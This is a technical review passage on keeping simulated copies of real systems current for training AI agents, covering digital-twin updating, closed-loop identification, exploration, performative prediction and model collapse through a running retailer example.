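Many copies used for AI training get no updates. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, reviewed 22 studies, collected up to June 2024, that used digital twins or similar copies to train AI. The simulator received automatic updates in 11 studies, updates on demand in 2, and none in 9. Seven of those nine still counted as digital twins in the survey, which classified copies by the direction in which data flows, but they would not count under the looser test of regular updating.

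Half of the studies were about communication networks, so the figures are a weak guide to other industries. The studies also tended to describe their simulators poorly, and some of the nine may have had an unreported update process.

The automatic updates relied on passive observation of the physical system. On-demand updates start when the copy lacks data. In one of the studies, the agent requested a situation for which the copy had little or no data. In such cases, the copy has to run an experiment on the physical system to get the missing data. Training can pause until the data arrives or continue in the meantime.

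The retailer handles 10,000 cases a month, so passive records will show a slower courier within days. But if customers return opened headphones only twice a month, collecting 50 examples would take more than two years. The retailer could instead have its staff order 50 pairs, open them and send them back. This would show how the warehouse treats such returns, but not what an annoyed customer would write about them. It also costs money, so the retailer has to decide which gaps are worth filling.

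### A health index for refinery models

Malik and Wicmandy work for KBC, which sells software that automates part of this maintenance for refineries. According to their article in the trade magazine PTQ (2026), engineers first choose the indicators to watch and set error tolerances for their site. The software then gives each model a health index based on how far its predictions deviate from plant data, how good the data is, and when and how engineers last calibrated the model. If the index crosses a threshold, the software starts recalibration and notifies the engineers. It identifies the parameters that most affect accuracy and tunes those.

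A pilot began in early 2024 at a complex that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The benefits that PTQ lists, such as saving more than 4,000 engineering hours a year, are the vendor's projections.

Including data quality in the index is sensible because it gives engineers a reason to inspect a suspicious sensor before they retune the model to match it. The choice of indicators and tolerances still determines which errors the software can detect. Retuning can also bring a structurally wrong model back within tolerance, just as a four-day delivery time gives the shop's copy the right average. An engineer should therefore check which parameters changed and whether their new values make physical sense.

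### Testing an update before using it

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process for a metal 3D printer. A laser melts the metal as the machine deposits it, and the depth of the molten pool affects whether the part has pores. The digital twin is a neural network that predicts the pool's temperature and depth 50 steps ahead, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser's power.

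With each new measurement, the software calculates how training on it would change part of the network. If these changes depart from their usual pattern, it raises an alarm. It then collects 300 new measurements and trains a spare version of the network, adding about 7,500 adjustable parameters and leaving the original 800,000 unchanged. It compares the spare with the working version on 50 further measurements, and replaces the working version only if the spare's errors are lower by a statistically significant margin. After three failed attempts in a row, the system can stop and refer the problem to a person.

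To test this, the researchers gradually changed the composition of the steel by about 7% during a print. The controller was supposed to keep the pool below its maximum depth at least 95% of the time. The table shows how often it failed.

| Treatment of the twin | Steps above the maximum depth |
|---|---:|
| No updates | 46% |
| Update at every step | 18% |
| Alarm, batch update and test | 15.5% |

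The full procedure did best, but it still exceeded the limit three times as often as intended, partly because its updates came late. The alarm came about 300 steps after the steel began to change, and collecting the data for the update and the test took at least another 350. In a simpler experiment with sudden changes, updating at every step generally gave better control than testing updates first because it avoided this delay, although the tested updates predicted more reliably once they were in place. The printer was itself a detailed physics simulation, so the method has not yet been tested with a real machine's sensors.

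In a run without depth limits, the alarm also sounded even though the steel had not changed again. The nozzle had risen into conditions that were scarce in the data for the previous update. The alarm can show that the network no longer fits, but not whether the system has changed or the conditions are unfamiliar. The retailer would likewise have to work out whether a slower courier or a rise in island orders had set off the alarm.

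Chen and colleagues chose the batch sizes and thresholds by engineering judgement rather than by systematic optimisation. Their test also checks only whether the new version is better than the old one, so people still have to decide how accurate the copy must be. If a new copy of the shop predicted 70% of refund decisions correctly and the old one 60%, the new one would pass, although neither would be good enough for training.

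### Simulated users on production code

Facebook avoided one source of staleness by running its simulation on its real back-end code instead of a separate copy. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe this simulation, called WW, in which bots acted as users but were isolated from real ones. Engineers made more than 100,000 changes to the company's code every week. A separate replica refreshed every four weeks would have been 200,000 changes behind on average, though most would have been irrelevant to any one simulation.

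WW was meant for finding weaknesses in the platform, not for training a model to deploy on it. In one use, a bot learned to find scam targets through reinforcement learning, while other bots followed rules for how targets behave. Engineers looked for changes to the platform that would hinder the scammer bot. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from end-user realism, the degree to which the bots behave like people. Running the simulation on production code provides platform realism, but it doesn't make the bots behave like people.

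WW also differed from the platform. Its bots called the back-end code directly rather than through the screens people see, so a confusing new button would not have affected them. Bots that could change things needed an artificial social network, which had to stay representative of the real one. People also had to decide how the bots should behave, tune the measures and alerts, and take turns on call in case something broke.

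The retailer could follow this example by running its current order software in the copy. If two of the three weekly changes are to that software, only one change a week still needs manual work, and the average number of missing changes falls from six to two. This works only if the copy also receives the current prices and policy settings, which the retailer may store separately from the code.

The tasks and their expected outcomes can also go out of date. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14. The updated software in the copy will reject a refund on day 20, but an old task may still list that refund as the correct outcome. The verifier will then fail an agent that correctly refuses it. After each policy change, someone should therefore search for the tasks that depend on the old rule.

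### When a maintainer leaves something out

If a maintainer misunderstands a policy and puts the mistake into the copy, it passes to an agent that handles 10,000 cases a month, whereas a clerk with the same misunderstanding mishandles only their own cases. If the verifier uses the same policy file, it will approve the agent's mistakes.

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong entries. Suppose the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers and nobody adds them to the copy. The agent never practises with a jammed locker or an expired collection code, and its score in the copy doesn't change because no task involves lockers. A reviewer could read hundreds of rollouts and find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare the subjects of recent live cases with those of the tasks to find the gap.

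Maintainers can treat their own edits much as Chen and colleagues treat updates to the printer's twin. Before releasing a new version of the copy, they can run recent live cases through the old and new versions and see which better matches what happened. They also need a record of who changed what and why, so they can reverse a bad edit and identify the agents that trained on it. The National Academies found that tools for tracking a twin's update history were still limited, although climate and atmospheric science had made more progress.

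Retraining more often doesn't make up for an old copy, and can make the agent worse. Suppose the whole copy still has the 30-day returns window after the shop has moved to 14 days. The current agent refuses 40% of return requests made on day 20, and refusing is now correct. The copy scores every refusal as a failure, and each round of training halves the share of refusals. After one monthly round, the agent refuses 20% of these requests. After four weekly rounds, it refuses only 2.5%, while its score on them in the copy has risen from 60% to 97.5%.

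The extra training also makes the mistake harder to correct. Once the maintainers fix the copy, reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only if the agent tries one. In a group of eight attempts, an agent that refuses 40% of the time has a 98% chance of refusing at least once. If it refuses only 2.5% of the time, the chance is 18%, so most groups would contain only failures and the agent would learn nothing from them. The engineers would probably have to add written examples of correct refusals.

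The retailer can prevent this by delaying a new policy until the copy, the tasks and the verifier all include it. This works only for changes the retailer makes itself. It learns about changes in its couriers and customers mostly from live records, which the deployed agent has already influenced.

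## How the deployed model changes the data used to correct the copy

A deployed agent affects the shop's records in two ways. It changes what happens, as when dissatisfied customers call their bank instead of writing to the shop. It also determines which situations appear in the records, because the records contain only the results of replies the agent gave, not of others it could have given. The next calibration carries both effects into the copy.

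### The repair that nobody offers

Suppose 200 customers a month report a faulty coffee machine, and the agent can offer either a refund or a repair. A refund settles 40% of these cases, since many customers would rather have a working machine than their money back. A repair would settle 60%, but in the copy it settles only 20%, a figure that a maintainer guessed when building the copy.

In the copy, refunds succeed twice as often as repairs, so the agent learns to offer only refunds. It makes 200 refunds in the live shop, and about 80 settle the case. When the maintainers compare the copy with the records, they find a 40% success rate in both and see nothing to correct. The copy predicts every observed outcome well, and no other agent would score higher in it. But repairs would have settled another 40 cases, and the 120 failures are almost a quarter of the 500 that the standard allows each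 month.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. Another year of records adds 2,400 refunds and no repairs, and no calibration method can correct a parameter that doesn't affect any of the measurements.

When the copy overrates an option, the error tends to get corrected, because training favours that option and the agent then uses it in the live shop. For example, if the copy assumed that 80% of customers would accept a repair, the agent would offer repairs, and the maintainers would see in the records that only 60% accepted and lower the figure. But the agent may never offer an option that the copy underrates, so the live records may contain no evidence of that error.

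### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. A system runs in closed loop when a controller chooses its actions based on what it measures. Identification means working out a model of the system from its records. This is harder in closed loop because the controller's choices limit what the records contain.

In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) analysed a controller that has to estimate which of several models describes its system. At each step, it selects the model that makes the observations so far most likely and takes the action prescribed for that model. They proved that the controller settles on a model that gives the right probabilities for the outcomes of the actions it ends up taking, but that model can still be wrong about every other action.

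*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) explains that the controller stops trying alternatives as the estimates settle. It also cites Mandl's 1974 result that the controller is guaranteed to find the true model if no two candidate models make the same prediction for any action in any situation. The shop does not meet this condition, because two copies that differ only in their repair rate make the same predictions about refunds.

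Let *V* be the success rate of an agent in a given system. Once the loop has settled,

*V*(copy, agent) = *V*(shop, agent) ≤ *V*(shop, best agent).

In the repair example, the agent scores 40% in both the copy and the shop, and the best possible score in the shop is 60%. Because the agent is the best one for the copy and scores the same in both, the best possible score in the copy can't exceed the best possible score in the shop. Mete, Singh and colleagues describe this as a built-in bias towards pessimistic models.

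*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in modern simulators that learn from an agent's records and then provide all of its training. The retailer's loop has the same structure, except that people help fit the copy.

### Deliberate exploration and what it costs

The remedy is to sometimes take actions that the copy rates as worse, in order to learn from them. Control engineers can do this by adding a small probing signal to the controller's commands. The signal has to vary enough, and engineers call this property persistent excitation. A signal is persistently exciting of order *n* if no weighted sum of its last *n* values is always zero, except the sum in which every weight is zero. A series of coin flips meets this condition at every order, but a signal that alternates between +1 and −1 fails at order 2, because any two neighbouring values add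 to zero.

Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems with Output Perturbation Limits*, prove for a common class of linear models that a probing signal of high enough order makes the system identifiable. No probing is needed if the controller is complex or slow enough relative to the system. When probing is needed, they choose the most informative signal that keeps the resulting disturbance within set limits. The retailer can follow the same plan, even though a shop isn't a linear system, by varying the agent's offers at random and limiting how many customers the experiment affects.

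Suppose the agent offers a repair to a random 5% of customers with faulty coffee machines, which comes to ten customers a month, and on average six accept. If the copy's 20% acceptance rate were right, six or more out of ten would accept less than 1% of the time, so one month of offers will often be enough to show that the copy is wrong. Measuring the true rate precisely takes longer, because the standard error is about 15 percentage points after ten offers and 7 points after fifty.

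Those fifty offers resolve ten more cases than refunds would have, but they would have resolved ten fewer if the copy had been right. The retailer can't know in advance whether trying an option will resolve more cases or fewer, and it may have hundreds of untested options. The agent also has to make the offers at random. If it offered repairs only to patient customers, the maintainers would learn how patient customers respond and might apply the result to everyone.

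An agent with a fixed exploration rate keeps losing reward this way even after the answer is clear. Researchers measure the loss as regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Mete, Singh and colleagues analyse a method from 1982 that fits a model to the records, with a bias towards models in which a high reward is possible. The records contain no evidence against a high repair rate, so this bias could push the estimate above 40%. The agent would then offer repairs, and the results would show whether the estimate was right. With this method, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it.

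Mete, Sheikh and colleagues built the same preference into the training of learned simulators. On a set of Atari games, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of human level. Optimism is riskier in the shop than in a game, because an optimistic copy of the shop would lead the agent to try its least tested offers on real customers.

Exploration has also worked on a live service, a short-video platform with billions of users, where *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it. A recommender that trains on viewers' responses learns nothing about videos it never shows, so the researchers reserved some slots for new and little-watched ones. A video no longer qualified for these slots once it had received a set number of positive responses. Over the following three months, 48% more videos reached 10,000 further positive responses than under the usual system, and 54%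 more reached 10 million. The usual system had therefore been failing to show enough of the videos that could become very popular, as well as those with smaller audiences.

An ordinary A/B test would have missed this effect because it divides only the users. Both groups share the same videos, so a video discovered by one group becomes available to the other. Su and colleagues divided the videos as well. They note that exploration often reduces engagement in the short term, so it looks like a mistake in a brief test. In a separate experiment, they randomly removed part of the catalogue, and the drop in satisfied daily users grew over the following weeks.

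*PIE* (2023) describes a test on another large recommender that separated the benefit of seeing unfamiliar content from the benefit of learning from users' responses to it. Strong connections between users and creators rose by 3.50% when the system did both, and by 0.55% when it showed the content but didn't learn from the responses. Users who saw no unfamiliar content gained nothing measurable from other users' data. The extra data therefore seems to have helped mainly where the system kept showing people unfamiliar content.

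### Records shaped by the previous algorithm

Exploration fills gaps in the records, but the existing records can also mislead, because the deployed model helped cause the outcomes in them. This effect has been measured in video streaming. A streaming player uses an algorithm to choose the picture quality of each short piece of video, and engineers often test new algorithms by replaying recorded download speeds in a simulator. Those speeds depend partly on the algorithm in use when they were recorded. If it chose low quality, the pieces were small, and many downloads finished before the connection reached full speed.

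In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) studied more than 230,000 sessions on Puffer, a streaming service that assigns algorithms to viewers at random. When they simulated a new algorithm by replaying records collected under an old one, the results looked more like the old algorithm's than the new one's. In one case, a conventional simulator predicted that video would stall 34% more under a retuned algorithm than under a rival, but on the live service it stalled 30% less.

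Their own simulator relies on the random assignment of viewers to algorithms. Each algorithm's viewers have, on average, the same underlying network conditions, so systematic differences between the groups must come from the algorithms. Using this fact reduced the average simulation error by 53% compared with an expert-designed simulator and by 61% compared with a standard machine-learned one. The retailer could similarly assign a small random share of cases to a different version of the agent, which would help the maintainers distinguish what customers are like from how the usual agent affects their behavior.

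### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that expects a visitor to like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast that a road will be clear can make that outcome less likely, because drivers crowd onto the road.

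*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, introduced the formal theory of how deploying a model changes the distribution of its data. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower average loss on the data it produced. Retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that changes to the model have only a weak effect on the data.

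A stable model need not be good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The agent that never offers repairs likewise collects no data that could show this choice is wrong.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can lead to the worst model available. In one version of its example, the model is a single number *θ*, and deploying it makes every data point *z* equal to 0.75*θ*. The loss is −*θz* + *θ*²/2, and lower is better. For any fixed *z*, the best choice is *θ* = *z*, so each round of retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75. Retraining therefore moves *θ* toward 0, where the loss is 0, although deploying any other *θ* gives a lower loss of −*θ*²/4.

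The first model, *θ* = 1, has a loss of −0.25. On the data this model produces, *θ* = 0.75 has a lower loss of −0.28. But deploying *θ* = 0.75 changes the data again, and its actual loss is −0.14. Each further round also appears to lower the loss, but raises it once the new model is deployed. The process converges to *θ* = 0, which is stable and has the highest loss of any model in the example.

### Hardt's stable signal

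The older convergence results require the model's influence to be small, which it often isn't. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can also work when the influence is strong, as long as some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose the retailer's agent suggests a replacement whenever a product has sold out. A model predicts how many hundred orders a month each replacement would get, and the agent suggests products with high predictions first. The orders then depend partly on the product's own appeal, *s*, and partly on the present prediction, *fₜ*:

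expected orders = *as* + *bfₜ*

Here *s* is the stable signal, *a* is its strength, and *b* is the strength of the feedback. Training chooses the next prediction, *f*, to minimise the average of (*f* − orders)² + *df*². The second term is a form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large predictions. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

2(*f* − *as* − *bfₜ*) + 2*df* = 0

Solving for *f* gives the next prediction:

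*fₜ₊₁* = (*as* + *bfₜ*) / (1 + *d*)

The prediction stops changing at *f* = *as* / (1 + *d* − *b*). Each round multiplies the distance from this value by *b* / (1 + *d*), so the predictions converge to it if *b* is between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*.

Suppose a steel kettle has an appeal of 0.9 and a glass one 0.6, but the first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 0.1 for steel and 0.7 for glass. With *a* = 0.2, the predictions change as follows.

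| Feedback and penalty | Distance multiplied each round by | Steel and glass after 5 rounds | Steel and glass after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *b* = 0.7, *d* = 0 | 0.7 | 0.52 and 0.45 | 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0 | 1.2 | 1.59 and 2.63 | 5.29 and 7.45 | None |
| *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.43 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

With moderate feedback, the steel kettle takes the lead in the fourth round. With strong feedback and no penalty, both predictions grow without limit and the glass kettle keeps its undeserved lead. Real orders would stop growing at some point, but the equation doesn't cap them. The penalty shrinks every new prediction by a third, so even the strong feedback dies out, and the steel kettle takes the lead in the seventh round.

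The penalty also makes the predictions too low. In the last row, the model eventually predicts 60 orders a month for the steel kettle, but the shop receives 90. The agent can still use these predictions to rank the kettles, but the retailer shouldn't use them to decide how much stock to order. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers.

Even the ranking can be wrong if the feedback is stronger for some products than for others. Suppose *d* = 0 and *b* is 0.7 for the steel kettle but 0.85 for the glass one, perhaps because the glass one looks better in photographs. The predictions converge to 0.6 for the steel kettle and 0.8 for the glass one, so the glass kettle stays in first place even though it is less appealing.

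Retraining can also converge slowly. If a click depends 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, Hardt expects retraining to settle on quality eventually. With *b* = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so a retailer that retrains monthly would need about seven months to halve the error.

The retailer could estimate the feedback from three successive models. In the first row of the table, the steel kettle's prediction goes from 0.10 to 0.25 to 0.355. The second change is 0.7 times the first, and this ratio equals *b* when there is no penalty. The method fails if the kettle's appeal or the strength of the feedback changes between rounds, which can easily happen in December.

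If the model entirely determines the outcome, *a* is zero and there is no signal to recover. The result also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, however rarely. An agent that never offers repairs breaks this condition, so retraining won't correct it and the retailer still needs exploration.

Applying the result to the retailer's whole loop is an inference. Hardt's main results concern models that train directly on live outcomes, with unlimited data. The retailer's agent trains in the copy, and live outcomes affect it only through the parameters that the maintainers adjust. Similar behaviour is plausible if the copy records demand for each kettle separately, but if it has one popularity figure for all kettles, the difference between steel and glass never reaches the agent.

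### When demand follows the recommendations

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon data to simulate an online retailer that regularly retrains its recommender on new purchases. Individual simulated customers bought a wider range of products over time, but purchases across the whole shop became concentrated on a few popular items. With some recommenders, customers' purchases also became more alike.

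*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by the same group, adds data from music streaming and finds that the effect on overall demand varies with the recommender and the type of product, though popular items often gain. Both studies simulated how customers respond to recommendations, so they are weaker evidence than the tests on live platforms. If the retailer's agent also concentrated demand on popular products, calibration would do the same in the copy, and the next agent would get less practice with unusual products.

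People's preferences may change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and their preferences move towards what the model produces. If training uses only the chosen outputs, any output with a large enough initial advantage can eventually displace all the others.

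Researchers tested this with an image generator and ten classes of picture. When the simulated users began with a preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate. When real pictures from all ten classes made up 90% of each training batch, the classes stayed close to equal whichever preference the users started with. A smaller share of real pictures was enough to keep four chosen classes above 8% each if the pictures were selected to protect those classes. Pictures selected this way did so with a third of each batch, while an even mix left all four classes below 8% even at half of each batch.

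These experiments used a formula to simulate users who preferred airplanes or cats from the start. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence of an existing preference growing stronger than of a model creating a new one.

In the shop, customers who have received vouchers for every complaint may begin to ask for vouchers. The records would accurately show this change, and the maintainers would be right to add such customers to the copy, but the next agent would then practise with customers whose expectations the last agent had shaped. To find out what customers would otherwise have asked for, the retailer would need to handle a randomly chosen group's complaints differently for long enough that those customers formed other habits.

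## What happens when a model learns from its own outputs

Every month the retailer's agent trains on rollouts it produced itself. In the simplest loop of this kind, a model generates data and the next model learns to imitate all of it, with no simulated copy or verifier. Model collapse is easiest to derive in this loop. Adding a copy and a verifier can slow or prevent collapse, depending on which errors they catch.

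### How imitation loses variety

Suppose the lengths of an agent's replies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 80 words and a standard deviation of 20. An engineer samples 100 replies and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 lengths most probable. The next agent's reply lengths follow the fitted distribution, and the engineer repeats the process.

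The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. It tends to come out slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With *n* samples,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

With 100 samples, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 generations, about 37% of it remains (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the expected variance falls from 400 to about 146.

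The mean also drifts, because each fit moves it a little at random. Over 100 generations, the total drift has a standard deviation of about 16 words. The replies become more alike and settle around a length reached by chance.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Most runs still lose variance, but a few end up with such a large variance that the average doesn't fall. After 100 generations, the median run keeps about 36% of the original variance with this correction and about 13% without it.

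More data slows the loss. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 generations. But a large dataset can still contain very few examples of a rare case. Suppose a language model writes the tasks for the copy, and 0.5% of them concern parcels held at customs. A batch of 200 tasks has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing none. If the next model learns how often each type occurs only from that batch, it will never write a customs task, and neither will any later model.

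Even if the batch contains a customs task, the type can be lost in the next round. The probability that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 86% after twelve. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the general result for a loop without real data. Eventually only one outcome remains, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original share. Customs tasks would therefore have a 99.5% chance of eventually disappearing and a 0.5% chance of becoming the only tasks the model writes.

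Sampling settings can speed this up. One such setting is temperature, and values below 1 make a language model favour outputs that are already likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each option's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are two options and one has a 5% probability, it makes up only 0.3% of the generated data, and less than 0.001% after a second generation. Xie and Hu warn that low temperatures and other narrow sampling settings remove rare outputs from the next training set.

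The percentages above apply to a simpler learner than a real language model, which learned about customs from its original training data and may write a customs task even if the last batch had none. The maintainers can also set the share of customs tasks directly. The agent's ways of handling a case are harder to protect, because only the agent produces them. If it splits a refund between a card and a gift balance in 0.5% of rollouts, that method can disappear just as customs tasks did.

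### Replacing data and keeping it

The term "model collapse" comes from a 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues, whose study Nature published in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that indiscriminate training on model outputs causes irreversible defects, and that rare cases in the original data (the tails of its distribution) disappear. They showed this in language models, a type of image generator and mixtures of normal distributions. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages. Rare cases disappear in the early stage, and in the late stage the outputs no longer reflect the structure of the original data.

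Xie and Hu list three sources of error that build up from one generation to the next. A finite sample misses some cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. The reply-length example has only the first of these, sampling error.

Before the Nature paper appeared, other researchers had questioned how the experiments used data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that most studies replaced the data in each round, so each model learned mainly or only from the one before it. They compared this with accumulation, in which every generation trains on the original data and everything generated since.

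Researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone (replacement) or on it and all the earlier ones, including the original (accumulation). Error on unseen stories rose for every model with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Because accumulation also gave later models more data, the researchers tested replacement with generated collections as large as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

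Keeping the original data did not prevent all deterioration. In an image generator trained on faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses stopped appearing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

### The π²/6 bound

They also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real data. Each later model learns from everything so far, including predictions by earlier models with fresh random noise added. If *E* is the first model's expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, the error of the *n*th model is

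with replacement: *nE*

with accumulation: *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) ≤ (π²/6)*E* ≈ 1.645*E*

If each generation's data replaces the previous data, its noise passes in full to the next generation, so the errors add up. If the data accumulates instead, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it first enters training, so its noise moves the model by 1/*i* as much. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore scaled by 1/*i*², and the sum of these factors never exceeds π²/6.

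| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger generated sets | Accumulation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | about 3.1 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of *E*. The middle column shows that the amount of data explains part of the benefit, but the numbers have a limit only in the loop that keeps the real data.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, and that the input variables are independent and have equal variance. Each round must add the same number of examples, at least two more than the number of input variables. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result to a large family of standard statistical models when the datasets are large. The limit holds even though the share of real data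 falls to 1/*G* by generation *G*.

The bound limits the damage but does not guarantee a benefit. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies the simpler problem of estimating an average. When all new data comes from earlier estimates, an estimate that weights all the data equally ends up with 1.645 times the variance of one that uses only the original real data. The generated data contains no new information about the average, so ignoring it works better.

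Old data is also less useful in the retailer's loop than in these models. Accumulating data keeps a model close to the original distribution, but the shop changes, and last year's cases may follow an outdated returns policy. The live records contain real customer messages and movements of money, but they also contain replies that earlier agents wrote. Only the replies from human colleagues are free of the agent's influence.

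### How much real data is enough

Most loops train on a mix of generated and real data. Amin and colleagues derive the exact variance when each round combines a fixed share of generated data with new real data and the learner can't tell which is which. If every round adds the same amount of data, 100 rounds of purely real data reduce the variance to 1% of its first-round value. With 25% generated data, it falls to about 2%. With 90%, it is still about 78%, so most of the benefit of the extra real data is lost. The way the variance falls over the rounds changes when generated data makes up half of each round.

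Amin and colleagues find a similar threshold in classification. They construct a simple case in which repeatedly choosing the model that best fits all the data stops making progress once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. They also prove that other algorithms can keep improving with any share of generated data, but they don't consider how much computation those algorithms need. The retailer has an easier problem because it can record where each example came from.

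Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, tried to explain why models collapse in some experiments and not in others. Their bound on the drift that builds up over *i* generations is proportional to (1 − (1 − *a*)*ⁱ*)/*a*, where *a* is the share of original real data in each training set. After 12 generations, this factor is 12 with no real data and 7.2 with 10% real data. It grows without limit in the first case, but never exceeds 10 in the second. With 50% real data, it never exceeds 2. The model must also be recursively stable, meaning that changing one original example makes little difference to its outputs many generations later.

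*Context Collapse* describes a result that sounds more pessimistic, a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the π²/6 bound, because a bounded error may never shrink. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, whereas strong collapse means that more data no longer helps. An agent that stays at 94% forever would avoid collapse by the first definition but still miss the retailer's standard.

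*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that predictions also depend on which data regime people consider realistic. It describes a third regime, in which real and generated data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. The error in experiments seemed to level off, though nobody had proved that it must. A retailer with a fixed monthly training budget is probably closest to this regime.

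### Carrying the model forward

The loop can pass on errors through both the data and the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The experiment started with OPT-125M, a small language model. Each generation continued 1,000 short passages of technical documentation, and the next generation trained only on those continuations. In one version, training always restarted from the original OPT-125M, while in the other it continued from the latest model.

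To measure variety, they turned each model's answers to a fixed set of prompts into vectors of 384 numbers that represent meaning. They then calculated the logarithm of a determinant, which measures how much of the 384-dimensional space the vectors fill. After 50 generations, this value had fallen by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 without them. Averaged over the dimensions, the spread was about 67% of its original value with restarts and 2% without them. Without restarts, the decline sped up at around generation 20.

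A second, more cautious measure fell by 142 with restarts but only by 2 without them, even though the collapse was worse without them. Gu and colleagues expected this measure to be less sensitive because it allows for the answers they left out being as varied as possible. The experiment used one small model, one kind of text and no filtering, so the effects may differ in size for a modern agent. The results still suggest that the retailer's habit of updating last month's agent adds a risk that restarting from a fixed model would reduce.

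### Code models that judged their own code

Programmers normally compile, test and review code before they keep it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested whether automatic filters could prevent collapse in four code models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some filters applied fixed rules, such as requiring that a program compile, or that it be long enough and not too repetitive. Others used the model's own assessment of its code. The table gives success rates on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, with the best filter of each kind.

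| Model | Before | After, no filter | After, fixed rule | After, own assessment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below its starting point. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of selected programs ran with the compile check, up from 33.4%, but none of the filters checked whether the programs gave correct answers.

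Song and colleagues describe filtering as a change in the proportions of the data:

share after filtering ∝ share before filtering × probability of passing

If everything the model writes is equally likely to pass the filter, filtering doesn't change the proportions of its different outputs, so training with the filter is identical to training without it. One paper proves that a model's assessment of its own work has no effect once the model reaches this state. In the paper's clearest example, the model's scores for its own code rose as its success rate fell.

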